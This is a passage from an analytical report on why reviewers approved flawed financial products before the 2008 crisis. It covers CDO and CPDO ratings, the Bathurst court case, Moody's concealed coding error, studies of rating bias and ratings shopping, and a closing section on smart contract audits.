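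300 + 200 × 150 × 300 × 125 = 1,125,000,300.

This multiplies pages by pages, as if the investor had to reread every MBS prospectus once for each page of the CDO prospectus above it. If each CDO takes 30,300 pages, as the same table has it, the total should be

300 + 125 × 30,300 = 3,787,800,

or about 300 times less. The trade press report *BoE stability chief* and the journalism magazine CJR both repeated the billion without correcting it.

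Haldane's point still holds with the smaller number. At two minutes a page, one person working full-time would need about 63 years to read the documents for the CDO-squared and six months for an ordinary CDO. A practiced reader could finish sooner, since much of the legal text is presumably standard and some MBS would appear in several CDOs, but not in a day.

### Hours to decide

Before CDOs, specialist investors bought the BBB tranches of MBS. They earned relatively high returns for the risk and took the time to go through electronic records of individual mortgages. Investors in the safer tranches could rely on these specialists to reject a bad pool. CDO managers displaced the specialists by accepting lower returns and shorter deadlines. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie 2011), an earlier study based on 87 interviews, cites a 2006 estimate that CDOs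 were buying about 90% of new BBB subprime tranches.

Traditional buyers had been able to spend a week on analysis, but by then buyers often had less than a day. Banks often sold every tranche of a new MBS within four hours. One CDO manager said his firm had set up expensive tools that could do much of the analysis in an hour or two.

These deadlines came from competition between buyers. A manager who insisted on another week would have lost the tranche to a rival. One of MacKenzie's interviewees described managers who complained about the quality of the mortgages but had "got to buy something" to earn their fees. These approvals look more like failures of incentives than of understanding, because the managers went ahead despite their doubts.

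### Ratings in place of mortgages

Most analysts never looked at the mortgages. They inferred each MBS tranche's chance of default from its existing rating and treated the tranche as if it were a company's bond. The rating agencies did the same. Standard & Poor's (S&P) had software that could run 500,000 scenarios in under a minute on an ordinary computer, because it modeled the tranches and not the mortgages behind them.

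To use this method, analysts needed a figure for correlation, but they had little data because MBS tranches had rarely defaulted. According to one of MacKenzie's interviewees, S&P chose 0.3 for two securities of the same type partly because it already used 0.3 for two companies in the same industry. Moody's used a similar figure. Neither figure looked reckless at the time, since one estimate for 1995 to 2002 had put the correlation between losses on different mortgage pools at only 0.06.

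In about 2006, some CDO specialists at one of the agencies, out of curiosity, used a simple model to simulate losses on the mortgage pools and recorded which BBB tranches defaulted in each simulation. The simulated correlation between tranches was around 0.8. A company can fail because of its own bad luck, such as losing a lawsuit, but pooling has already removed most such risk from an MBS. By treating tranches like companies, the agencies gave credit for diversification twice, once in rating the MBS and again in rating the CDO.

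In the two-bond example, raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.8 raises the senior tranche's chance of failure from 3.7% to 8.2%. The agencies' correlation was an input to a Gaussian copula, so it isn't quite the same quantity as ρ, but raising it also makes the senior tranche more likely to fail. One interviewee told MacKenzie that even a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs of BBB tranches uneconomic to create.

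The specialists thought their method was simplistic, never wrote it up, and had no responsibility for rating these CDOs. But they had found perhaps the most important error in the ratings without a million runs of Intex, so it is hard to call that error a failure of comprehension. MacKenzie attributes it largely to the division of labor. At each agency, one group rated MBS and another rated CDOs, using the first group's results. When a CDO-squared consisted of corporate debt, a single group handled every layer and examined the underlying companies. There were far fewer companies than mortgages, however, so the smaller workload may explain part of the difference.

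Many investors relied on the rating agencies, which were also short of time. At the peak in 2006, Moody's rated more than two new CDOs every business day. Hardie and MacKenzie argue that the agencies' fees could not have paid for a full analysis, but they also say that Moody's reportedly didn't subscribe to Intex. A $1.5 million subscription, spread over 500 CDOs a year, would have cost $3,000 per CDO. Moody's seems to have made too little effort, even if a subscription alone would not have made a full analysis possible.

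### Firms that saw the danger

According to one of Hardie and MacKenzie's interviewees, Goldman Sachs did have a workable method. It combined the ratings shortcut with some analysis of the underlying mortgages and needed a "computer farm" in New Jersey. MacKenzie dates the method to around 2006 and reports that its results seem to have been much more pessimistic than the standard ones. He could not establish whether they influenced Goldman's decision in late 2006 to sell or hedge its mortgage holdings.

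A bank that builds and trades many CDOs can spread the cost of such a system over all of them, and it can profit from bad news about a CDO by betting against it. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a report by a US Senate subcommittee, found that Goldman bet against Timberwolf while marketing it to clients, and profited at their expense. So a buyer's 7 cents per mortgage is a poor estimate of what studying Timberwolf was worth to Goldman.

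Hedge funds that bet against mortgages had a similar advantage. John Paulson made $15 billion for his fund in 2007, mainly from such bets. Funds could also take their time, because the opportunity would not vanish within hours. Hardie and MacKenzie note that the best-known of these investors mostly bet against MBS, although bets against CDOs would have paid more. They suggest that CDOs may have been too hard for even these investors to analyze. Bets against MBS may also have been easier to arrange.

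To turn down a CDO, these investors only needed a good reason to doubt its rating, such as lax mortgage lending. They didn't have to estimate how likely many different outcomes were, which is necessary to price a CDO and which the analysts had failed to do. The interviewee who avoided CDO-squareds because he couldn't analyze them made the right decision without running the model.

### Banks that lost money on their own deals

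Citigroup lost $34.1 billion on mortgage CDOs, Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion and UBS $21.9 billion, according to MacKenzie. Hardie and MacKenzie take such losses as a sign that the banks had no useful inside knowledge. But banks had other reasons to keep the safest tranches, which typically paid only about 0.25% above the benchmark interest rate and were hard to sell. US rules also made them cheap to hold, because banks needed less capital for the highest-rated CDO tranches (Miller 2023, *Regulation, CDO Exposures, and Debt Guarantees through the Financial Crisis*).

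A bank can lose money even when some of its staff recognized the risk. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, an account of the bank's own inquiry, describes UBS analysts warning about subprime mortgages while its CDO and mortgage-backed securities teams asked for permission to take more risk.

A trade at Morgan Stanley is stronger evidence of misunderstanding, because the traders were not disposing of leftovers from their own deals. They expected BBB mortgage securities to fail and had bought insurance on $2 billion of them. To cover the premiums, they sold insurance on about $16 billion of triple-A CDO tranches. Those CDOs consisted largely of the same kind of BBB securities, so the second bet was likely to lose if the first one won, and it cost Morgan Stanley $9 billion.

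Merrill Lynch could have sold $2 billion of such tranches to the same traders, but it turned them down over a difference of $800,000 a year, so it probably did not expect the tranches to default. MacKenzie thinks that a specialist in corporate CDOs elsewhere in Morgan Stanley would have seen the flaw in the trade immediately, so a colleague's advice would apparently have helped the traders more than a faster computer.

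### Interviews after a crash

Hardie and MacKenzie first heard of Intex in January 2009, when interviewees had reason to defend their part in the crash. Many banks faced lawsuits, and public relations staff sat in on some of MacKenzie's interviews. Other interviewees left their buildings to meet him in a cafe. He found many of his interviewees through earlier ones and does not claim they were representative. Of the 90 people in the later study, 72 were rating agency staff, quantitative modelers, or people who arranged, brokered or traded the securities. The study does not list investors who bought and held triple-A tranches as a separate group, although they were the ones relying on everyone else's approval.

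Hindsight may also have changed what people remembered. Hardie and MacKenzie report an interviewee's claim that market participants widely understood 0.3 to be far too low. Three years earlier, MacKenzie had written that, as far as he could tell, nobody had clearly foreseen how dangerous the figure would prove. People may have had vague doubts that they later remembered as firmer. Hindsight could not have affected the 29 interviews MacKenzie conducted before the crisis, but those were mainly about corporate CDOs.

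Interviewees can describe the analysis they ran, and anyone with the old software and data could check how long it took. Interviewees are much less reliable about what they would have done with more time. An analyst with a month and a thousand computers might still have used a model that assumed house prices would keep rising, as Fitch did.

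## Two faulty AAA ratings, from a court judgment and a regulator's report

In 2006, S&P and Moody's each made a serious mistake in giving their top grade to a new kind of security called a *constant proportion debt obligation* (CPDO). S&P relied on a false figure from the bank selling the product. Moody's had an error in its own computer code and kept the ratings after an analyst found the error. An Australian court and the US securities regulator later obtained internal emails, so the reviewers' reasoning is much better documented here than in the interviews about CDOs.

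### How a CPDO worked

A CPDO sold insurance against companies defaulting on their debts. It did this through *credit default swaps*, contracts in which the seller collects a regular premium and pays out if a company defaults. The *spread* is the yearly premium as a percentage of the amount insured. A typical CPDO sold insurance on two standard lists of companies, one North American and one European, in equal shares.

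A CPDO that sells insurance at a fixed premium is also betting that the market price won't rise. Suppose it sells five years of cover at 0.36% a year and the market price then rises to 0.46%. Its contract now pays 0.10 percentage points a year less than the market rate, so getting out of it costs roughly 0.5% of the amount insured. A CPDO could insure up to 15 times the money that investors had put in. With $1 million from investors, it could insure $15 million and collect $54,000 a year in premiums, but this small price rise would lose it about $75,000 even without any defaults.

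Gordy and Willemann (2010), in *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations*, give a typical formula for how much insurance the CPDO had to sell for each dollar invested:

leverage = multiplier × (value of promised payments − value of assets) / (spread × years remaining).

The difference in the numerator is the shortfall, which is what the CPDO still owes investors and managers minus its assets. A loss increases the shortfall, so under the rule, the manager bet more after losing, up to the cap. If the assets covered all the remaining payments, the manager stopped selling insurance and held cash. If they fell to about 10% of the original investment, the deal ended and investors received whatever was left.

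The Dutch bank ABN Amro, which invented the CPDO in 2006, compared this rule to a casino strategy of doubling the bet after each loss, and noted that most of the time you can "bet yourself out of the hole". The strategy depended on *mean reversion*, the tendency of spreads to drift back to their usual level. After a rise, new contracts paid higher premiums, and they gained value if spreads then fell. A long rise without a fall would wipe the investors out. The first CPDO paid 2 percentage points a year above the benchmark interest rate in return for this risk, while ordinary triple-A company debt paid close to the benchmark.

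### The volatility that S&P did not calculate

Local councils in New South Wales sued after losing more than 90% of their investment in constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs). In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)*, the trial judge, Jagot (2012), explained how the notes had received their AAA rating.

S&P's test was a Monte Carlo simulation, usually of 100,000 runs. For an AAA, the CPDO had to default in fewer than 0.728% of the runs. ABN Amro knew this because S&P had rated its earlier products and because it had hired two former S&P employees. It ran the simulation itself, found a set of inputs that would pass, and pressed S&P to adopt them. S&P had also adapted its model from one that ABN Amro had built for an earlier product.

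| Input | S&P's earlier figure | ABN Amro's proposal | S&P's final choice | Market record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility of the spread | 35% | 25% | 15% | about 28% |
| Long-run average spread | 0.72% | 1.00% | 0.40% for one year, then 0.80% | a little over 0.50% |
| Spread at the start | – | 0.36% | 0.36% | about 0.36% |

*Volatility* measures how much the spread moves. At 28% a year, a typical daily movement is about 1.8% of the spread's level, and at 15% it is about 0.9%. Higher volatility produces more runs in which the spread rises ruinously. With ABN Amro's other inputs, S&P's earlier figure of 35% would have ruled out an AAA rating.

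In five written messages, ABN Amro told S&P that volatility since the indices began had been 15%. Jagot could not establish where the number came from. It made the bank's proposed 25% look cautious, and S&P accepted it without checking. Jagot found that S&P could easily have calculated the volatility itself, and that without this error S&P would have had no rational basis for an AAA rating. The European index had existed only since June 2004, so the calculation needed about two years of daily prices and a spreadsheet. This was an unusually clear failure of effort, because the calculation did not require understanding a CPDO.

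S&P's rating committee did question another input, the assumption that spreads would average 1.00% over ten years. Spreads had been around 0.40% or lower for some time, so the committee thought that average was too high and asked for a scenario with lower spreads. But it believed that the recent low spreads had come with a volatility of 15%, so it lowered the volatility too. The new volatility assumption was worse than the generous spread assumption the committee had challenged.

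S&P then assumed that spreads would average 0.40% for one year and 0.80% for the other nine. It knew that the CPDO would fail the AAA test if the low period lasted two years. Jagot found no rational reason for choosing one year except that it produced the AAA. More time or expertise would not have helped a reviewer who chose the assumption for its result. The choice looks like an incentive failure, since ABN Amro had hired S&P and wanted an AAA. The trade publication GlobalCapital, in *Using S&P as a punchbag distracts from bigger questions*, argued that ratings would remain vulnerable to such pressure as long as issuers paid for them.

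The modelled CPDO did better when the long-run spread was higher, even though higher spreads mean that investors see more risk. This may have been a real property of the strategy, which collected larger premiums at higher spreads, or a flaw in the model, which did not increase defaults when spreads rose. Even after hearing the experts, Jagot could not determine which it was. This is the most plausible example in the case of S&P failing to understand what it approved, though it could have refused the AAA rating without settling the question.

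### A question from investors that never reached S&P

The CPDO replaced its contracts every six months. Cover with four and a half years left usually costs less than cover for five years, so closing the old contracts normally brought a small gain. ABN Amro and S&P included this gain in their models. Jagot considered the assumption defensible, but removing it alone lowered the modelled grade from AAA to below investment grade.

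Neither model included an offsetting cost. Closing the old contracts would be more expensive if rating agencies had downgraded some of the insured companies in the meantime. Several potential investors noticed this and asked the seller, ABN Amro, whether S&P had taken it into account. ABN Amro decided not to ask S&P, because it feared opening "a can of worms" and losing its lead over competing banks.

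### Ratings for the Rembrandt notes

ABN Amro then created Australian versions called Rembrandt notes. S&P modeled Rembrandt 2006-2 in early August with a starting spread of 0.36%, but did not assign the rating until 5 September. By then the spread had fallen to about 0.32%, which lowered the premiums, and at that spread the note would have missed the AAA threshold. S&P had not realized how much the starting spread mattered, although ABN Amro's original modeling results showed it. This was another effort failure, because S&P already had those results and only needed to rerun the model.

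On 31 October, S&P rated the next version, Rembrandt 2006-3, without modeling it. ABN Amro had described it as a copy of the previous note. S&P treated its old approval as covering a new note in a changed market, which resembles a scope failure, but the old approval was itself unsound, and by October S&P knew about two of its defects. It had recognized that spreads were now too low for an AAA and that the volatility assumption should be 25%. Correcting either one would have ruled out the rating.

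By this time S&P employees were writing to each other about "a crisis in CPDO land". A senior analyst who had worked on the rating called it "analytical bs at its worst" and wrote that the ratings had nothing to do with the model. The claim about the model was exaggerated, since S&P had chosen its assumptions to get past the model's threshold. A colleague in New York thought that ABN Amro had "bulldozed" the rating through. The colleague suggested either defending all the assumptions or changing them only for future deals, because the AAA had attracted so much attention. S&P treated Rembrandt 2006-3 as an existing deal and kept the old assumptions. Its reviewers understood enough to refuse, so this last approval was a failure of incentives.

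### The buyers and the 2014 appeal

Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), which served councils in New South Wales, bought A$45 million of Rembrandt 2006-3 notes and resold about A$16 million of them to 13 councils. When S&P downgraded the notes in February 2008, LGFS's investment policy no longer allowed it to hold them, so it sold the rest to its parent company at a loss of nearly A$16 million. Even a correct AAA rating would have covered only the promised payments, not the price LGFS could get if it had to sell early. The councils kept their notes until October 2008, when the assets fell to the 10% floor.

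The councils' own decisions to buy were comprehension failures, since their staff could not have analyzed a CPDO. Jagot nevertheless held that the councils had acted reasonably in relying on the rating and on LGFS. Varma's *On rating Rembrandts* quotes a passage from the full judgment in which she compared the opposite view to letting only people who understand the principles of flight travel by plane. The comparison is a little generous to the councils, because passengers can rely on decades of safe flights and the CPDO was a few months old.

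On appeal in 2014, S&P accepted that the rating was flawed but denied that it owed investors a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them, arguing that it had no contract with them and did not know who they would be. All three judges rejected this argument, according to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014). S&P knew that buyers of these notes would rely on its opinion, and none of them could "second-guess" it. It also knew the size of the issue and the minimum purchase, which limited the number of buyers to 80.

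The duty was to take reasonable care in forming and expressing an opinion about credit risk, so an agency that took such care would not be liable just because the notes later collapsed. The Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* (2015) describes the original ruling as probably the first judgment against a rating agency for negligence and misleading conduct. S&P, ABN Amro and LGFS each had to pay a third of the councils' losses.

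Clarke and Edwards (2014), in *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal*, doubted that an English court would agree. They argued that investors who can't assess a product should pay an adviser who can, or put their money elsewhere. Most of the councils thought LGFS was such an adviser. But LGFS was losing business to firms that sold CDOs, and it needed a product of its own to sell. Jagot found that it had failed to disclose this conflict of interest.

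### The coding error at Moody's

Moody's had no model for CPDOs when the product appeared, so it built one. The US securities regulator, the SEC, described what happened next in a 2010 report. Moody's gave its top grade, Aaa, to a first CPDO in September 2006 and had rated notes from eleven more issuers by the end of the year. In January 2007, an investment bank's model produced a different result from Moody's on a new deal. An analyst in New York investigated and found a coding error in Moody's model. The error had raised the model's output for eleven of the twelve issuers by 1.5 to 3.5 *notches*, the steps on the rating scale. Three notches below Aaa is Aa3. The affected notes were worth just under $1 billion.

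The original mistake seems to have been a failure of effort, since one analyst could find the error once someone asked the right question. But a member of the rating committee later wrote, on 24 January, that the risk to the firm's reputation was so important that he or she was inclined to "minimize ratings impact". The writer would rather accept milder assumptions, as long as they were within a possible range, than allow even a hint that the model had a bug.

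Moody's corrected the code on 12 February but did not change the ratings, and on 27 April the committee voted not to downgrade the notes. The notes were performing well, so a downgrade would have been hard to explain without disclosing the error. The committee also considered Moody's existing bad press in Europe, the effect on investors who had relied on the ratings, and its wish not to confirm a competitor's criticism. Moody's own rules forbade it to hold back a rating change because of such effects. This was an incentive failure, because the committee members knew about the error and kept the ratings partly to protect the firm.

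When the committee began downgrading the notes in January 2008, it cited market conditions and did not mention the error. The *Financial Times* revealed the error in May. Moody's then investigated, acknowledged that some committee members had considered inappropriate factors, and dismissed three managers.

According to Gordy and Willemann, the newspaper also alleged that Moody's made two other changes to its method while fixing the code, and that these changes allowed new CPDOs to keep getting Aaa. Gordy and Willemann could not identify both changes with confidence, but they tested several possibilities and concluded that neither the bug nor the changes explained why the ratings failed. The first CPDO to default was a UBS deal that lasted eight months. Moody's had rated it Aaa in March 2007, a month after correcting the code.

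### Whether complexity made the reviewers dependent

Complexity helps to explain why S&P borrowed ABN Amro's model. A CPDO's result depended on the whole path of spreads over ten years, and at the end of October 2006 S&P still had not finished its own model. ABN Amro had already worked out which inputs mattered most, and at least one person at S&P thought that the bank had "gamed" the model, whether or not it meant to. But S&P could look up the market prices behind the volatility figure without the bank's help, so it had no reason to depend on ABN Amro for that number.

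Moody's did build its own model, which is how it caught the coding error. Two separate calculations are likely to contain different mistakes, so if their results differ, at least one is wrong. If Moody's had borrowed the bank's model, the results would have matched regardless of any errors in it. Still, Moody's had rated notes from twelve issuers before anyone raised the discrepancy. A bank whose own model produced a lower rating than Moody's was offering would have had little reason to complain.

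Separate models can also share a bad assumption. Gordy and Willemann tested S&P's model with the volatility already raised to 25%, starting from the actual spread of about 0.32% in March 2007. The simulated spread never rose above 1.02% in 10 million years, but the actual spread reached about 1.45% within eleven months. The Moody's model did no better. Spreads in late 2007 were comparable to those of 2002, so the models should not have made them nearly impossible. S&P's abandoned figure of 35% would have matched the typical size of daily movements before the crisis but still made very large movements too rare.

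Correcting the volatility would therefore have prevented the AAA without showing S&P the right grade. Gordy and Willemann suggest that reliable ratings for products like this may be impossible, and Varma thinks that agencies should not have rated CPDOs at all. If they are right, giving any precise grade reflected a failure to understand the product. But a reviewer can refuse a grade without knowing the correct one. In April 2007, two agencies that had not rated the first CPDOs published their own analyses. Fitch concluded that the first CPDOs did not deserve even an AA. DBRS found that reasonable models could justify an AAA and a BBB equally well. Both agencies had a motive to criticize a competitor's rating, but their reports show that an agency could see how fragile the AAA was despite the product's complexity.

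DBRS's finding also suggests how complexity made the incentive problem worse. When reasonable assumptions can lead to any rating from BBB to AAA, a reviewer who wants an AAA can choose assumptions that produce it and defend each one separately. S&P did something like this when it used a single year of low spreads, though Jagot found that choice indefensible. The Moody's email proposed using the same freedom to hide a bug.

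### Evidence from two investigations

The S&P emails date from October 2006, two years before the councils' notes collapsed. A court can compare such emails with the firm's modeling records and question the people who wrote them. Testimony given years later is less reliable. Creditflux's *S&P analyst can't explain emails in CPDO case, reports newspaper* (2011) says that one S&P analyst at the Bathurst trial could not explain an internal email. In a later case about its CDO ratings, S&P itself argued that long delays damage witnesses' memories, as Shariff (2025) records in *YAF Master v S&P Global, Inc (Applications for Leave)*. The SEC's account was tested less than Jagot's, because the regulator was unsure of its jurisdiction and did not bring a fraud case.

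Neither investigation can show how often agencies made decisions like these. The Bathurst case reached court because the notes collapsed and the buyers sued. The Moody's case became public because a newspaper obtained internal documents, and the SEC concluded that the committee members had expected to break the rules undetected. Other committees may have broken the rules without being caught. Banton Group's *Further Amended Originating Application* (2023) describes a later class action covering buyers of many CDOs and CPDOs that S&P rated AA− or higher. It consists of allegations, and even a successful claim would not show how carefully S&P had rated other deals. Records of how often agencies departed from their models across many deals would be better evidence of how common such decisions were.

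## Statistical studies of credit ratings and smart contract audits

Researchers have studied how common bad approvals are by comparing hundreds or thousands of approvals with what later happened to the securities or programs.

These comparisons can also help to separate mistakes caused by misunderstanding from mistakes caused by incentives. If raters couldn't work out how CDOs behaved, some of their mistakes should have been too harsh and others too generous, and another analyst with the same information should have done no better. If they were protecting their business, their mistakes should have favored the client, and an analyst with no client to please should have done better. The direction of the mistakes is imperfect evidence, because raters who all misunderstand a product in the same way can also err in one direction, as the agencies did with default correlation.

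### Larger triple-A tranches than the model allowed

A rating agency's CDO model calculates what share of a pool is safe enough for a triple-A rating. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) compared this figure with the share that one of the three big agencies rated triple-A, using 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007.

On average, the triple-A share was 12.1 percentage points larger than the model's figure. In a $500 million CDO, that would be about $60 million of securities sold as triple-A that would have received a lower grade under the model. The difference, which Griffin and Tang call an adjustment, was positive in 84% of the deals, whereas random errors would have been positive about as often as negative.

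The agency made its largest adjustments to the deals with the smallest triple-A shares under the model. In the lowest fifth of deals by modeled share, the average triple-A share was 42.6% under the model and 69.4% in the agency's ratings. In the highest fifth, the adjustment was close to zero and the agency rated an average of 85.3% triple-A. CDOs with very different pools therefore ended up with fairly similar amounts of triple-A.

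Griffin and Tang found that insurance, the manager's experience and several other protections did not explain the adjustments. Such protections can give an honest analyst good reason to depart from a model, for instance if an insurance policy protects investors in a way the model ignores. Deals with larger adjustments also had worse downgrades by July 2009, so the analysts' judgment seems to have made the ratings less accurate.

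The agency was also not applying its published standard, which set a maximum chance of default for each grade. Of the triple-A CDOs completed before April 2007, only 1.4% met the triple-A limit, and 92.4% met only the AA limit. From about April 1, 2007, most new CDOs met the triple-A limit exactly, so the agency was evidently able to apply it. The failure to apply the standard earlier added only 2.7 percentage points to the triple-A share. But Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had applied the standard and not made the adjustments, the tranches sold as triple-A would have earned an average grade of BBB and been worth $86 billion less across the 916 deals.

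These departures are hard to attribute to a lack of understanding, because the agency's own model had produced the lower figure. The model wasn't especially opaque either. Griffin and Tang built a simple simulation from average information about each pool, and its results had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's. The triple-A shares the agency finally approved had a correlation of only 0.49 with the model's.

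However, this method compares the ratings with the model's output, so it can't detect errors in the model itself, such as a default correlation that was far too low. Incentives may explain why the ratings were higher than the model implied without explaining why the model was so wrong.

### The same deals, checked by a department without clients

In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang later compared two departments of a single agency. The ratings department dealt with the investment banks and assigned the grades, and the surveillance department monitored the deals afterwards. Both used the same model, but each chose its own inputs. The main sample was 355 CDOs on which the surveillance department had reported within 180 days of the rating.

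Surveillance analysts assumed a higher default correlation in 58.6% of the deals and a lower one in 38.9%. They judged the underlying assets at least one notch worse in 36.8% of deals and at least one notch better in 9.9%. These inputs raised the loss that a pool had to survive for a triple-A grade by an average of 1.6 percentage points, from about 32.5%.

The surveillance department's figures predicted later downgrades better. Triple-A tranches fell further in deals where that department had raised the correlation more. The effect was modest. An average-sized increase went with roughly 9% higher odds of a worse downgrade.

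Some of the difference could have come from changes in the pools, since CDOs often bought assets after receiving their ratings. But the departments also disagreed about CDOs that already owned nearly all their assets, and about deals from before the mortgage market deteriorated in 2007. The other department is also unlikely to have had better resources, because people in the industry generally believed that the ratings department paid better and had more staff.

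Griffin and Tang then applied the agency's own triple-A test to the surveillance department's loss figures. About one CDO in five had at least one triple-A tranche that failed. The agency apparently did not act on these warnings.

This comparison separates the two explanations better than any other in the research on ratings, because the firm, the model and the deals were the same and only one department had clients to keep. If CDOs had been too hard for the agency's analysts, the surveillance department should have struggled just as much.

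However, the gap between the departments raised the modeled losses by only about 5%, which would not have warned anyone of what happened in 2008. Both departments relied on the same model and presumably shared its errors.

Complexity may have made it easier for the ratings department to choose favorable inputs, but Griffin and Tang found no clear sign that more complex CDOs had more biased inputs. The difference in assumed correlation was most common in CDOs made of asset-backed securities such as MBS, but the difference in asset quality was similar for those CDOs, simpler ones made of company loans, and CDO-squareds.

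### Why complexity can make shopping for ratings pay

Issuers have paid for credit ratings since the early 1970s, but until shortly before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies upgraded securities more often than they downgraded them. If issuer payment biases ratings, it is odd that the problem took so long to appear. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Did Asset Complexity Trigger Ratings Bias?*, propose that the growing complexity of assets triggered the bias.

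In their model, every agency is honest and its estimates are right on average. The issuer sees the estimates and decides which to publish. For a simple security, the agencies nearly agree, so the issuer gains little by hiding an estimate. It publishes them all, because investors pay more when they are less uncertain. For a complex security, the agencies can disagree widely, and the issuer may do better by publishing only the most favorable rating, a practice called *ratings shopping*.

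The bias comes from the issuer's choice of which rating to publish. Suppose that each of two agencies is equally likely to rate a security one notch too high or too low, independently of the other. The higher of the two ratings will be too high three times out of four, so an issuer who always publishes it will overstate the grade by half a notch on average. If the security is harder to judge and each agency errs by three notches, the average overstatement grows to one and a half notches. Adding a third agency raises it to two and a quarter notches, so Skreta and Veldkamp warn that more competition between agencies can make published ratings worse.

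In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, issuers profit from shopping for ratings only when a product is complex enough that the agencies' disagreement outweighs the cost of leaving investors less certain. Above that threshold, an issuer may prefer a more complex product because it brings a wider choice of ratings. Shopping raises prices only while investors are unaware of it, since informed buyers would discount a rating that the issuer had picked. Skreta and Veldkamp point out that sales of CDOs backed by structured securities grew from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006, so investors who judged ratings by the record of simpler products could easily have been misled.

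In this model, bias arises because the maker of an artifact can choose among reviewers after seeing their opinions, even though no reviewer does anything wrong. Skreta and Veldkamp add that complexity can make agencies easier to pressure, since more of the rating then depends on judgment, as it did with CPDOs.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2012), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, used 2,790 CDOs to test the shopping theory, which holds that issuers hide the worse rating. If they did, many CDOs should have had only one rating, and those should have performed poorly. But of the triple-A tranches rated by Moody's or S&P, 84.7% by value were rated by both. Those tranches were also more likely to default than triple-A tranches rated by only one of the two. Pure shopping therefore can't be the main reason for the inflated ratings.

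Moody's and S&P disagreed, as the theory requires. In the 724 deals for which Griffin and colleagues had both agencies' inputs, the estimated probabilities of default differed by 30% on average, and the default correlations by 58%. Yet the two agencies usually approved triple-A tranches of exactly the same size. When Moody's assumptions supported 10% more triple-A than S&P's, S&P typically approved about 4% more triple-A than its own model allowed. Griffin and colleagues call it *catering* when the stricter agency relaxes its standard to match a competitor.

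When the market collapsed, S&P downgraded a deal more severely than Moody's did if S&P had originally judged it riskier than Moody's had. S&P's analysis had therefore contained useful information about risk that the matching triple-A ratings concealed. This is strong evidence of an incentive failure, although both agencies could still have underestimated the risk of nearly every deal.

Evidence from Europe also fits poorly with the theory of ratings shopping. *Do multiple credit ratings signal complexity* examined triple-A tranches of European mortgage-backed securities from before 2007. Tranches with more ratings were more expensive for the issuer to fund, whereas the shopping theory predicts that they should be cheaper. Perhaps issuers bought extra ratings for the securities that investors found hardest to judge.

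### Longer prospectuses and more defaults

To test whether ratings were less informative for complex products, researchers need to measure each deal's complexity. Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2016) developed such a measure for mortgage-backed securities in *Complexity in Structured Finance*. Their sample contained 2,050 American deals from 1999 to 2007, mostly backed by subprime and other risky mortgages and divided into 22,395 securities.

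The index combined five counts: the groups of loans in a deal, the tranches, the pages in the main offering document, the pages about the mortgages, and the pages about how investors would share the payments. The average deal had two loan groups, 16 tranches and 147 pages. The deal with the highest score had 10 loan groups, 68 tranches and 391 pages.

By August 2013, 37% of the AAA securities had defaulted, compared with 80% of those rated AA and about 95% of those rated A or BBB. The ratings ranked the securities roughly in order of risk, but they were much too high overall.

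Ghent and colleagues compared securities with the same rating and year of issue, adjusting for deal size, the location of the homes and several other features. Securities from deals that were one standard deviation more complex defaulted at a rate 2.7 percentage points higher. One standard deviation is about the difference between a middling deal and one more complex than five-sixths of the others. For triple-A securities, the default rate was 6.2 points higher, enough to raise the average from 37% to about 43%. For lower grades, it was only 0.7 points higher, which was not statistically significant, but almost all of those securities defaulted anyway, so greater complexity could not raise the rate much.

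A triple-A grade was therefore weaker evidence of safety for a complex deal than for a simple one. In effect, the agencies graded complex deals more leniently. Ghent and colleagues did not test whether any agency did this knowingly. The pattern is equally consistent with analysts being unable to follow the payment rules and with analysts using the extra room for judgment to please the issuer.

Complex deals contained slightly worse mortgages, with a foreclosure rate 0.56 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of complexity, but this explains little of the link between complexity and default. When Ghent and colleagues adjusted for foreclosures, the link fell only from 2.7 to 2.6 points. More complex deals also did worse than simpler ones from the same bank, so the link was not simply due to bad banks preferring complex deals.

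The structure itself may have hurt senior investors. Some payment rules let cash flow to the junior tranches while the mortgages were still performing well, which left less to protect the senior tranches later. The issuer usually kept the most junior tranche. Ghent and colleagues cite Carrington Capital Management, which collected the mortgage payments for some deals and also owned their most junior tranche. It could release millions of dollars to itself by changing the terms of overdue loans so that they counted as up to date.

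Investors received no extra return for the added risk of complexity. An increase of one standard deviation in complexity lowered the interest margin by about a hundredth of a percentage point. But investors had recognized some other risks that the letter grade didn't reflect, since among securities with the same grade, those that paid a higher margin defaulted more often.

These buyers probably went wrong partly because they put in too little effort. At two minutes a page, the average document takes about five hours to read. Banks often sold a whole deal in four hours, but traditional buyers used to take a week. Working out how 27 pages of payment rules would work in a recession takes much longer than reading them, and Ghent and colleagues suggest that investors who did not expect house prices to fall saw little reason to pay for that work.

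Ghent and colleagues suspect that issuers added complexity deliberately to make their products harder to compare, though they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of what issuers intended. The loan groups within a deal were much alike, which counts against the more benign explanation that issuers wanted to give different buyers different kinds of loans. The groups' average credit scores typically differed from the deal's average by about 7 points, compared with 21 points between deals.

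### Counting hacked protocols that had an audit

Suppose a security firm announces that thieves have robbed 76 smart contract projects that had passed an audit. How strongly this counts against audits depends on how many projects had audits and how many were robbed without one.

*Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,108 *protocols* launched between January 2020 and January 2025. Protocols are online financial services, such as lending and trading, that use smart contracts. The researchers matched them to nearly 10,000 audit reports and a list of more than 300 security breaches.

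About 46% of the protocols had hired an auditor before launch, and about 4%, or roughly 164, suffered a breach within six months. If audits made no difference, about 46% of those 164, or 76, would have been audited.

In the raw data, audited protocols were breached more often than unaudited ones. Developers are more likely to pay for an audit when their protocol is risky, so this difference doesn't show that audits cause breaches. Landsman and colleagues found that audits were more common among protocols that rely on *oracles*, services that supply outside data such as market prices, and among those that operate on several blockchains. Both features give thieves more ways to break in.

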